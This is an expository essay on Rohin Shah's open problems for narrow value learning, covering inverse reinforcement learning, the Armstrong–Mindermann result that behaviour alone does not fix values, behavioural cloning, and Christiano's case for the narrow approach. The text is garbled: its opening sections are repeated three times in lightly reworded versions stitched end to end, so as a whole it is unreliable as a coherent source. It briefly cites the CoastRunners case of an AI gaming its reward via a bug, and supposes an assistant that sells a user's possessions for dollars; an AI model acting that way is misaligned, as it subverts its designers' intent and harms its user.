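# Rohin Shah's Open Problems for Narrow Value Learning

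## What narrow value learning is and how it differs from ambitious value learning

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system works out what people want from evidence about them, such as their actions or their choices, instead of following an objective that a programmer has written out in full. The approach comes in two versions. Ambitious value learning means inferring a description of human values good enough to define the best behaviour in every possible situation. Narrow value learning means learning to produce the behaviour people want in some limited domain, or learning the subgoals and instrumental values they are pursuing. (An instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else; a terminal value is something the person wants for its own sake.)

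Rohin Shah compared narrow and ambitious value learning in *Value Learning*, a sequence of eighteen posts he assembled on the AI Alignment Forum between late 2018 and February 2019. Other researchers wrote some of the posts. Shah was then a graduate student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences*, 2019). He also ran a weekly digest of alignment research, which he founded in 2018, and later became a researcher at DeepMind (EA Forum, *Alignment Newsletter*).

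The last research post before the sequence's conclusion, "Future directions for narrow value learning", appeared on 26 January 2019. It is a list of open problems, and Shah did not mean it to be exhaustive. Three days later Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, described its contents as directions he was "particularly interested in from a long-term perspective". There are eight of them, in three groups:

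- **The big picture:** avoiding the dangers of goal-directed systems, which pursue an objective across many situations; and coping with the fact that people do not fully know their own values.
- **Human-AI interaction:** what the system should assume about the human; how it should manage the interaction so as to learn most; and how people should give feedback, which Shah calls the human policy.
- **Finding and using preference information:** new sources of data; conflicts between sources; and generalization to new environments.

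### Rewards and how to infer them

A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and a reinforcement learning system learns to maximize the total it collects. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the racing game CoastRunners, where an AI system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

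Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would serve. But behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan suggested to Shah that a system has to learn how people are trying to do things in order to learn what they are trying to do, and Shah agreed.

Most IRL methods assume how people choose, typically that they choose well apart from random slips. Researchers call it misspecification when such an assumption is false, or when the true reward function is not among the candidates the system considers. Suppose a student means to revise every evening but watches television instead. A model that allows only random slips can't explain a slip that recurs every night, so it infers that the student prefers television to passing the exam, and more evenings of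 data strengthen that wrong inference.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah treats the ambitious version as a proposed answer to the question of what behaviour we would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. He therefore assumes the system has unlimited computing power and almost unlimited data. It can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of a life leading up to it, and observe what happens. From this data it extracts an explicit utility function (here, a reward function that may depend on the whole history) and maximizes it. The appeal is that such a system could make the world better for people than they could themselves, whereas one that only imitates them can at best match them.

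Suppose, then, that the system can already predict everything a person would do in every situation. Two things remain unknown: the person's reward function, and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Here are two accounts of someone who always picks tea over coffee:

- Tea is worth +1 and coffee −1, and a perfect planner picks the highest number: tea.
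- Tea is worth −1 and coffee +1, and a perfectly bad planner picks the lowest number: tea.

The two accounts predict the same choices for the rest of the person's life, so no further observation can distinguish between them. But a system that acts on the second account will bring the person coffee to help.

In general, let *p* be a planner, *R* a reward function and *π* the resulting behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. Define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*, so −*p* and −*R* explain the behaviour as well as *p* and *R* do. The behaviour also fits a person who cares about nothing and has a planner that outputs *π* whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed behaviour. They then apply an existing bound on regret, the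 gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible in that environment, and observation has not ruled out that reward function.

Most of their paper explains why it doesn't help to prefer the simplest account, which is the natural repair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. In any pair that fits the person, applying the planner to the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The degenerate accounts are barely longer than this minimum, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into "a planner that does this regardless". A realistic account of someone's biases and goals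 needs more detail. And reversing two signs turns the realistic account into its exact opposite while adding almost no length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language to favour the right answer, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People infer one another's goals fairly well. In the comments under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's post of November 2018, one reader imagined two business owners, one optimizing for profit and the other "anti-optimising for negative profit", and doubted there was any relevant difference between them. Shah said he would disbelieve the second description, since he has strong priors that people optimize for things they want. He was not sure why people guess goals as well as they do. Another reader suggested that we do it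 by simulating other people on very similar hardware, our own brains, and pointed out that we do worse with people whose minds work unusually.

A prior of this kind easily rules out the perfectly bad planner. It helps much less with the student and the television, where weak will and a real taste for television are both ordinary explanations. So the theorem leaves room for inferring values, but only with an assumption that the data cannot supply. Shah is pessimistic because, to outdo people, a system needs a model of their mistakes, and people are complicated enough that any explicit model will be wrong. The error then passes into a function that the system maximizes everywhere. He did not call the project hopeless, and the same post collects attempts to find a utility function that is good enough without being exact. But he told readers of *What is ambitious value learning?* that the ambitious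 version was "probably not what we should be aiming for".

### Two definitions of the narrow version

In *What is narrow value learning?* (January 2019), Shah describes the alternative of producing the behaviour we want in a narrow domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest case is imitation learning, where a system copies a supervisor and so cannot outperform them. A system that learns from a person's preferences over behaviour can outperform that person, because people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves. Nearly all existing work on preference learning is narrow in this sense, including most work on IRL.

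The domain can be large. A program that learns what food Shah likes is very specific, while one that works out his life goals and helps him achieve them in the short and long term is very general. If the domain includes all possible inputs, the system behaves well everywhere, which sounds like ambitious value learning. But Shah defined ambitious value learning as a way of *defining* the best behaviour, and narrow value learning by the behaviour a system actually shows. The most general form of narrow value learning therefore combines ambitious value learning with some practical method of producing the behaviour it defines.

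Paul Christiano drew the distinction before Shah, in an October 2015 post that also appears on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He described two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could carry on if the person died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilization we would want. Over months or years, it might also pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own if it thought they would serve the person better. At the narrow end, the system learns the person's short-term goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognize as errors, but it does not replace those goals with very different ones.

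Shah's definition mentions behaviour and Christiano's mentions goals. Behavioural cloning is a good test of whether the two definitions coincide. A cloning system trains on records of situations and actions, and outputs the action the demonstrator would probably have taken. It need not represent any aim, and this can affect what it does. One commenter imagined a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a system that can predict the details of X but not of Y. Cloning yields X half the time and some crazy attempt at Y the other half. IRL learns that X must earn a decent reward, since otherwise the person would not do it, and sticks to X.

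Another commenter told Shah that cloning fits his definition but seems not to fit Christiano's. Shah agreed that it fits his own but was unsure about Christiano's. He would have counted cloning under both, because a sufficiently good clone would have to learn instrumental goals and values to work effectively in its domain. He said that he had stretched the term on purpose and that he thought of the two definitions as different ways of pointing at the same thing.

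That reply is convincing for capable systems but weak for simple ones. A small network that copies steering angles on one stretch of road satisfies Shah's definition without learning anyone's subgoals. This exception matters little, because the eight problems are about what happens as systems become more powerful.

Shah thinks that following social norms probably doesn't count as narrow value learning, because norms mostly concern what not to do, belong to groups, and don't specify one best course of action to optimize for.

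### Christiano's case for the narrow version

Christiano thought the narrow approach "probably takes us much further than it at first appears", though he conceded that building something like an assistant that books appointments looks like a poor way to learn to control a machine more intelligent than its owner. A sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans can, we will eventually want to use those plans, and it is not clear that anything short of the fully ambitious approach can handle that. He gave three arguments for the narrow approach.

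The first concerns instrumental goals, the things people want as means to other ends. Some of these are very general, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A system could learn these goals and pursue them as capably as it can. It would not necessarily lose out to less scrupulous competitors, and whatever it acquired would stay under human control. It would need a robust grasp of a concept like "meaningful control", which is difficult, but it would not need to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict. It could also keep gathering data and querying its users as their interactions with it changed.

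Christiano's second argument is that even if a system cannot infer what people want for the distant future, it might infer their preferences well enough to help them deliberate, by removing errors that they themselves would count as errors. The outcome of this better deliberation could then serve as the standard, so that an action is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after thinking at length. A commenter on the forum's copy of the post objected that human deliberation may only be safe because of the constraints people face. For example, someone might want to alter their own mind to be certain that God exists, and only then deliberate further. They can't do this at present, and in time they may come to see that it was a bad idea. An assistant that served the short-term wish would remove the constraint that protected them. I do not see an answer to this in Christiano's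 text, where he assumes that errors in deliberation run against the deliberator's short-term objectives, whereas in this example the short-term objective is the error.

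## What narrow value learning is and how it differs from ambitious value learning

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system works out what people want from evidence about them, such as their actions or their choices, instead of following an objective that a programmer has written out in full. The approach comes in two versions. Ambitious value learning means inferring a description of human values good enough to define the best behaviour in every possible situation. Narrow value learning means learning to produce the behaviour people want in some limited domain, or learning the subgoals and instrumental values they are pursuing. (An instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else; a terminal value is something the person wants for its own sake.)

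Rohin Shah compared narrow and ambitious value learning in *Value Learning*, a sequence of eighteen posts by him and other researchers that he assembled on the AI Alignment Forum between late 2018 and February 2019. He was then a graduate student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences*, 2019). He also ran a weekly digest of alignment research, which he founded in 2018, and later became a researcher at DeepMind (EA Forum, *Alignment Newsletter*).

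The last research post before the sequence's conclusion, "Future directions for narrow value learning", appeared on 26 January 2019. It is a list of open problems, and Shah did not mean it to be exhaustive. Three days later Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, described its contents as directions he was "particularly interested in from a long-term perspective". There are eight of them, in three groups:

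- The big picture: avoiding the dangers of goal-directed systems, which pursue an objective across many situations; and coping with the fact that people do not fully know their own values.
- Human-AI interaction: what the system should assume about the human; how it should manage the interaction so as to learn most; and how people should give feedback, which Shah calls the human policy.
- Finding and using preference information: new sources of data; conflicts between sources; and generalization to new environments.

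### Rewards and how to infer them

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, and a reinforcement learning system learns to make the total as large as it can. Writing a good rule by hand is hard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the racing game CoastRunners, where an AI system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

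Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would serve. But behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan suggested to Shah that a system has to learn how people are trying to do things in order to learn what they are trying to do, and Shah agreed.

Most IRL methods assume the "how", typically that people choose well apart from random slips. Researchers call it misspecification when such an assumption is false, or when the true reward function is not among the candidates the system considers. For example, a student might mean to revise every evening but watch television instead. A model that allows only random slips can't treat a slip that recurs every night as a mistake, so it infers that the student likes television more than passing the exam, and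 more evenings of data strengthen that wrong conclusion.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

*What is ambitious value learning?* presents ambitious value learning as a proposed definition of the behaviour we want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. Shah therefore assumes unlimited computing power and almost unlimited data. The system can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of a life leading up to it, and observe what the person does. From this data it infers an explicit utility function (here, a reward function that may depend on the whole history) and maximizes it. The approach is attractive because a system that maximizes what people care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves, while a system that only imitates them can at best match them.

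Suppose, then, that the system can already predict everything a person would do in every situation. Two things remain unknown: the person's reward function, and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Here are two accounts of someone who always picks tea over coffee:

- Tea is worth +1 and coffee −1, and a perfect planner picks the highest number: tea.
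- Tea is worth −1 and coffee +1, and a perfectly bad planner picks the lowest number: tea.

The two accounts always predict the same choices, so further observation of the person cannot show which is correct. But a system that adopts the second account will bring the person coffee.

In general, suppose a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into behaviour *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The reversed planner −*p* does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. A third account also fits, in which the person cares about nothing and has a planner that outputs *π* whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed behaviour. They then apply an existing bound on regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function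 under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible in that environment, and observation has not ruled out any reward function.

Most of their argument explains why the natural repair, preferring the simplest account, fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. If a pair fits the person, a program can reproduce the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The degenerate accounts are almost that short, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into "a planner that does this whatever the reward". A realistic account of someone's biases and goals needs more detail. Reversing two signs also turns the realistic account into its exact opposite while adding almost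 no length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. One could choose a language that favours the right answer, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People infer one another's goals fairly well. In the comments under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's November 2018 post, one reader imagined two business owners, one optimizing for profit and the other "anti-optimising for negative profit", and doubted that there was any relevant difference between them. Shah said he would disbelieve the second description because he has strong priors that people optimize for things they want. He was not sure why people guess goals as well as they do. Another reader suggested that we understand other people by simulating them on very similar hardware, our own brains, and noted that we do worse with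 people whose minds work unusually.

A prior of this kind easily rules out the perfectly bad planner. It helps much less with the student and the television, because both readings (weak will, or a real taste for television) are ordinary. So values can still be inferred despite the theorem, but only with an assumption that the data cannot supply. Shah is pessimistic because a system needs a model of people's mistakes to outdo them, and people are complicated enough that any explicit model will be wrong. The error then passes into a function that the system maximizes everywhere. He did not call the project hopeless, and the same post collects attempts to find a utility function that is good enough without being exact. But he wrote in *What is ambitious value learning?* that the ambitious version was "probably not what we should be aiming for".

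### Two definitions of the narrow version

In *What is narrow value learning?* (January 2019), Shah describes the alternative of producing the behaviour we want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest case is imitation learning, where a system copies a supervisor and so cannot do better than the supervisor. A system that learns from a person's preferences over behaviour can do better than that person, because people can often judge behaviour they could not produce themselves. Nearly all existing work on preference learning is narrow in this sense, including most work on inverse reinforcement learning.

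The domain of narrow value learning can range from very specific, such as learning what food Shah likes, to very general, such as working out his life goals and successfully helping him with them in the short and long term. If the domain includes all possible inputs, the system behaves well everywhere, which sounds like ambitious value learning. But for Shah, ambitious value learning is a way of defining the best behaviour, while narrow value learning is about the behaviour a system actually shows. The most general form of narrow value learning therefore combines ambitious value learning with a practical method of producing the behaviour it defines.

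Paul Christiano drew this distinction before Shah, in an October 2015 post that also appears on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He described the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep acting on them if the person died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization we would want. Over months or years, it might also pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own, if those better served the person's real wishes. At the narrow end, the system learns a person's short-term goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognize as errors, but it does not replace these goals with very different ones.

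Shah's definition mentions behaviour, while Christiano's mentions goals. Behavioural cloning is a good test of whether the two coincide, because a cloning system need not represent any goal. It trains on records of situations and actions, and outputs whatever action the demonstrator would probably have taken. One commenter gave an example of how this can affect what the system does. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system can predict the details of X but not of Y. A cloning system would do X half the time and make a wildly wrong attempt at Y the other half. An IRL system would infer that X must earn a decent reward, since otherwise the person would not do it, and would do only X.

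Another commenter told Shah that cloning fits his definition but seems to fall outside Christiano's. Shah agreed that it fits his own but was unsure that it falls outside Christiano's. He would have counted cloning under both, because a sufficiently good clone would have to learn instrumental goals and values to work effectively in its domain. He said that he had stretched the term on purpose, and that he thought of the two definitions as different ways of describing the same thing.

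That reply is convincing for capable systems but weak for simple ones. A small network that copies steering angles on one stretch of road satisfies Shah's definition without learning anyone's subgoals. This exception matters little, because the eight problems are about what happens as systems become more powerful.

Shah thinks following social norms probably does not count as narrow value learning, because norms are mostly about what not to do, belong to groups, and do not specify one best course of action to optimize for.

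### Christiano's case for the narrow version

Christiano conceded that narrow value learning, which might produce an assistant that books appointments, seems poorly suited to controlling a machine more intelligent than its owner. A sufficiently intelligent machine will make much better long-term plans than humans do, we will eventually want to use those plans, and it is not clear that anything short of ambitious value learning can handle that. He still thought the narrow approach "probably takes us much further than it at first appears", and gave three arguments.

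Some of people's instrumental goals are very general, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A system could learn these goals and pursue them as ingeniously as it can. It would not necessarily lose out to its competitors, and whatever it acquired would stay under human control. It would need a robust grasp of a concept like "meaningful control", which is demanding. But it would not need to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict, and it could keep gathering data and querying its users as their interactions with it changed.

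Christiano next argues that even if a system cannot infer what people want for the distant future, it might infer their preferences well enough to help them deliberate, by removing errors they would otherwise make. The outcome of this better deliberation could then serve as the standard, so that an action is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after thinking at length. A commenter on the forum's copy of the post replied that human deliberation may be safe only because of the constraints people face. For example, someone might want to alter their own mind so as to be certain that God exists, and only then deliberate further. They can't do this at present, and in time they may see that it was a bad idea, but an assistant that served the short-term wish would remove the constraint that protected them. The example conflicts with Christiano's assumption that errors in deliberation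 run against the deliberator's short-term objectives, because here the short-term objective is itself the error.

Helping people with their short-term goals might also be enough through bootstrapping, since people working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. Christiano expected good narrow value learning to simplify the control problem significantly, even for superintelligent systems, but he acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand the relationship very well.

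### Dollars, resources and terminal values

Instrumental values can expire. People want dollars because dollars buy things, and would stop wanting them if they no longer did. A commenter in the same discussion asked how the system would know that this had happened. "By default, it doesn't," Shah answered. He said somebody has to actively work to keep the learner on track, and he knew of no literature on the subject.

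The commenter replied that after a massive devaluation, a system still relying on the old lesson might sell all of its user's other possessions for dollars. The commenter asked whether the user would have to foresee this and supply new data, and what the system would do if the user were asleep. Shah thought it quite possible that the system could work out when it needed more data. He was also picturing a milder case, in which a person's priorities shift slightly and the system has to notice before errors compound, but not immediately. Until then, it could carry on as before and, where unsure, preserve option value, which is the value of keeping choices open until more is known.

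But option value may be hard for a narrow learner to learn. The commenter compared it to a big multiplication table, which is easy to extend for someone who understands multiplication but very hard for someone who has only memorized the entries. Keeping options open is a simple idea given a set of terminal goals, which the narrow learner doesn't have. Shah replied that long-term instrumental goals might be enough to make caution worthwhile, though over a short horizon it could be better to guess the most likely goal and pursue it. He asked that most of this be treated as speculation.

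The same difficulty is sharper for resources. A system could learn what each resource is worth in the circumstances it has already seen, which is relatively easy but will not generalize well. Or it could learn what a resource *is*, and infer in an unfamiliar setting what counts as one and how to trade one against another. Shah had something closer to the second in mind. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this without at least a rough idea of what the resources are ultimately for, and noted that people rely heavily on a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values when they guess one another's narrower wishes.

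Shah conceded that he expected the system to have some idea of its users' terminal values, such as that they do not want to die, that they probably want conscious experience to continue into the future, and that they prefer happiness to suffering. But he thought it would not be able to turn this into a function to maximize directly. The commenter compared the system to a human assistant, who has a good idea of what the boss ultimately cares about without trying to maximize it. Shah hoped that such a system would be corrigible, meaning that it would try to help its overseers and let them correct it.

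So the line between narrow and ambitious value learning is blurrier than the definitions suggest. Both kinds of learner have some model of what people ultimately want, but they differ in how exact the model must be and how the system uses it. I think the distinction is still useful, because a rough model that helps a system interpret a request can be wrong in places without making every action wrong.

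## What narrow value learning is and how it differs from ambitious value learning

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system works out what people want from evidence about them, such as their actions or their choices, instead of following an objective that a programmer has written out in full. The approach comes in two versions. Ambitious value learning means inferring a description of human values good enough to define the best behaviour in every possible situation. Narrow value learning means learning to produce the behaviour people want in some limited domain, or learning the subgoals and instrumental values they are pursuing. (An instrumental value is something a person wants as a means to something else; a terminal value is something the person wants for its own sake.)

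Rohin Shah compared the two versions in *Value Learning*, a sequence of eighteen posts that he assembled on the AI Alignment Forum between late 2018 and February 2019. Other researchers wrote some of the posts. Shah was then a graduate student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019). He also ran a weekly digest of alignment research, which he had founded in 2018, and later became a researcher at DeepMind, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

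The last research post before the sequence's conclusion, "Future directions for narrow value learning", appeared on 26 January 2019. It is a list of open problems, and Shah did not mean it to be exhaustive. Three days later Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, described its contents as directions he was "particularly interested in from a long-term perspective". There are eight of them, in three groups:

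- The big picture: avoiding the dangers of goal-directed systems, which pursue an objective across many situations; and coping with the fact that people do not fully know their own values.
- Human-AI interaction: what the system should assume about the human; how it should manage the interaction so as to learn most; and how people should give feedback, which Shah calls the human policy.
- Finding and using preference information: new sources of data; conflicts between sources; and generalization to new environments.

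### Rewards and how to infer them

A reward function gives each state or outcome a number, and a reinforcement learning system learns to collect as large a total as it can. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites the racing game CoastRunners, where an AI system never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

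Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward function that the behaviour would serve. This is difficult because behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan suggested to Shah that a system has to learn how people are trying to do things in order to learn what they are trying to do, and Shah agreed.

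Most IRL methods assume how people choose, typically that they choose well apart from random mistakes. Researchers call a model misspecified when such an assumption is false, or when the true reward function is not among the candidates the system considers. For example, a student might plan to revise every evening but watch television instead. A model that allows only random mistakes can't explain one that recurs every night, so it wrongly infers that the student likes television more than passing the exam, and more evenings of data strengthen that inference.

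### Why behaviour alone does not fix values

In *What is ambitious value learning?* Shah presents ambitious value learning as a proposed way to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system, leaving aside how to compute it. He therefore assumes the system has unlimited computing power and almost unlimited data. It can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of a life leading up to it, and watch what happens. From these observations it extracts an explicit utility function (here, a reward function that may depend on the whole history) and maximizes it. A system that maximizes what people care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves, whereas one that only imitates them can at best match them.

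Suppose, then, that the system can already predict everything a person would do in every situation. Two things remain unknown: the person's reward function, and what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Here are two accounts of someone who always picks tea over coffee:

- Tea is worth +1 and coffee −1, and a perfect planner picks the highest number: tea.
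- Tea is worth −1 and coffee +1, and a perfectly bad planner picks the lowest number: tea.

The two accounts predict the same thing for every choice the person will make, so no further observation can distinguish them. But a system that adopts the second will bring coffee to help.

In general, a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into behaviour *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The reversed planner −*p* does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *π* as well. The behaviour also fits a person who cares about nothing and whose planner outputs *π* whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner makes it fit the observed behaviour, so observation alone rules none out. They then borrow a bound on regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function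 is at least half the largest possible in that environment.

Much of their argument is about why the natural repair, preferring the simplest account, fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. If a pair fits the person, a program can reproduce the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The degenerate accounts are almost that simple, because a few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into a planner that behaves that way regardless of the reward. A realistic account of someone's biases and goals needs more detail, and reversing two signs turns it into its exact opposite while adding almost no length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language,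 one could rig a language to favour the right answer, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

People infer one another's goals fairly well. In the comments under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's post of November 2018, one reader imagined two business owners, one optimizing for profit and the other "anti-optimising for negative profit", and doubted that there was any relevant difference between them. Shah said he would disbelieve the second description because he has strong priors that people optimize for things they want. He was not sure why people infer goals as well as they do. Another reader suggested that we simulate other people using our own brains, which are very similar to theirs, and pointed out that we do worse with people whose minds work unusually.

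A prior of this kind easily rules out the perfectly bad planner. It helps much less with the student and the television, because weak will and a real taste for television are both ordinary explanations. So the theorem leaves room for inferring values, but only with an assumption that the data cannot supply. Shah is pessimistic because, to outdo people, a system needs a model of their mistakes, and people are complicated enough that any explicit model will be wrong. The error then passes into a function that the system maximizes everywhere. He did not call the project hopeless, and the same post collects attempts to find a utility function that is good enough without being exact. But he wrote in *What is ambitious value learning?* that the ambitious version was "probably not what we should be aiming for".

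### Two definitions of the narrow version

Shah's alternative to ambitious value learning, described in *What is narrow value learning?* (January 2019), is to produce the behaviour we want in some narrow domain without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest case is imitation learning, where a system copies a supervisor and so cannot outperform them. A system that learns from a person's preferences over behaviour can outperform that person, because people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves. Nearly all existing work on preference learning is narrow, including most work on inverse reinforcement learning.

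The domain of narrow value learning can range from very specific, such as learning what food Shah likes, to very general, such as working out his life goals and successfully helping him with them in the short and long term. If the domain includes all possible inputs, the system behaves well everywhere, which sounds like ambitious value learning. The two still differ, which Shah found annoying, because he had defined ambitious value learning as a way of *defining* the best behaviour and narrow value learning by the behaviour a system actually shows. The most general narrow value learning is therefore ambitious value learning plus some practical method of getting the behaviour it defines.

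Paul Christiano drew this distinction before Shah, in an October 2015 post that also appears on Arbital as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He described two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an AI system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could carry on if the person died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization we would want. Over months or years, it might also pursue subgoals quite different from the person's own if those better served the person's real wishes. At the narrow end, the system learns a person's short-term goals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what the person would recognize as errors, but it does not replace those goals with very different ones.

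Shah's definition mentions behaviour and Christiano's mentions goals. Behavioural cloning is a good test of whether the two definitions coincide. A cloning system trains on records of situations and actions, and outputs whatever action the demonstrator would probably have taken. It need not represent any aim, and this can affect what it does. One commenter imagined a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a system that can predict the details of X but not of Y. Cloning would produce X half the time and a crazy attempt at Y the other half. IRL would learn that X must earn a decent reward, since otherwise the person would not do it, and would do only X.

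Another commenter told Shah that cloning fits his definition but doesn't seem to fit Christiano's. Shah agreed with the first point but was unsure of the second. He would have counted cloning under both, because a sufficiently good clone would have to learn instrumental goals and values to work effectively in its domain. He said he had deliberately broadened the term, and that he thought of the two definitions as different ways of pointing at the same thing.

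That reply is convincing for capable systems but weak for simple ones. A small network that copies steering angles on one stretch of road satisfies Shah's definition without learning anyone's subgoals. This exception matters little, since the eight problems are about what happens as systems become more powerful.

Shah thinks following social norms probably doesn't count as narrow value learning, because norms mostly concern what not to do, belong to groups, and don't single out one best course of action to optimize for.

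### Christiano's case for the narrow version

Christiano conceded at the outset that an assistant that books appointments looks like a poor answer to the problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its owner. A sufficiently intelligent machine will make much better long-term plans than humans do, we will eventually want to use those plans, and it is not clear that anything short of ambitious value learning can handle that. But he thought narrow value learning "probably takes us much further than it at first appears", and gave three arguments.

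A system could learn instrumental goals, which people pursue as means to other ends. Some of these are very general, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A system that pursued these goals as ingeniously as it could would not necessarily lose out to its competitors, and whatever it acquired would stay under human control. It would need a robust understanding of a concept like "meaningful control", which is a demanding requirement. But it would not need to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict, and it could keep gathering data and querying its users as their interactions with it changed.

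Christiano next argues that even if a system cannot infer what people want for the distant future, it might infer their preferences well enough to help them deliberate, by removing errors they would otherwise make. The outcome of this better deliberation could then serve as the standard, so that an action is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after thinking at length. A commenter on the forum's copy of the post objected that human deliberation may be safe only because of the constraints people face. For example, someone might want to alter their own mind to be certain that God exists, and only then deliberate further. They can't do this at present, and in time they may come to see that it was a bad idea. An assistant that served the short-term wish would remove the constraint that had protected them. Christiano had assumed that errors in deliberation conflict with the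 deliberator's short-term objectives, but in this example the short-term objective is itself the error.

Through bootstrapping, people working with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with their short-term goals might be enough. Christiano expected good narrow value learning to simplify the control problem significantly, even for superintelligent systems, but acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand the relationship very well.

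### Dollars, resources and terminal values

People can stop holding an instrumental value when it no longer serves its purpose. For example, they want dollars because dollars buy things, and would stop wanting them if they no longer did. In the same comments, someone asked how the system would know that this had happened. Shah answered, "By default, it doesn't." He said somebody has to actively work to keep the learner on track, and that he knew of no literature on the subject.

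The commenter replied that after a massive devaluation, a system still relying on the old lesson might sell all of its user's other possessions for dollars. The commenter asked whether the user has to foresee this and supply new data, and what the system does if the user is asleep. Shah thought it quite possible for the system to work out when it needed more data. He was also picturing a milder case, in which a person's priorities shift slightly and the system has to notice before errors compound, but not immediately. Until then, it could carry on as before and, where unsure, preserve option value, which is the value of keeping choices open until more is known.

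But a narrow learner may find option value hard to learn. The commenter compared it to a big multiplication table, which is easy to extend if you understand multiplication and very hard if you have only memorized the entries. Keeping options open is a simple idea given a set of terminal goals, which the narrow learner doesn't have. Shah replied that long-term instrumental goals might be enough to make caution worthwhile, though over a short horizon it could be better to guess the most likely goal and pursue it. He asked readers to treat most of this as speculation.

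The same difficulty is sharper with resources. A system could learn what each resource is worth in the circumstances it has already seen, which is relatively easy but will not generalize well. Or it could learn what a resource *is*, and infer in an unfamiliar setting what counts as one and how to trade one against another. Shah had something closer to the second in mind. The commenter doubted that a system could do this without at least a rough idea of what the resources are ultimately for, and noted that people rely heavily on a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values when they guess one another's narrower wishes.

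Shah conceded that he expected the system to have some idea of terminal values: that its users do not want to die, that they probably want conscious experience to continue, and that they prefer happiness to suffering. But it would not be able to turn this into a function to maximize directly. The commenter compared the system to a human assistant, who has a good idea of what the boss ultimately cares about without trying to maximize it. Shah hoped that such a system would be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help its overseers and lets them correct it.

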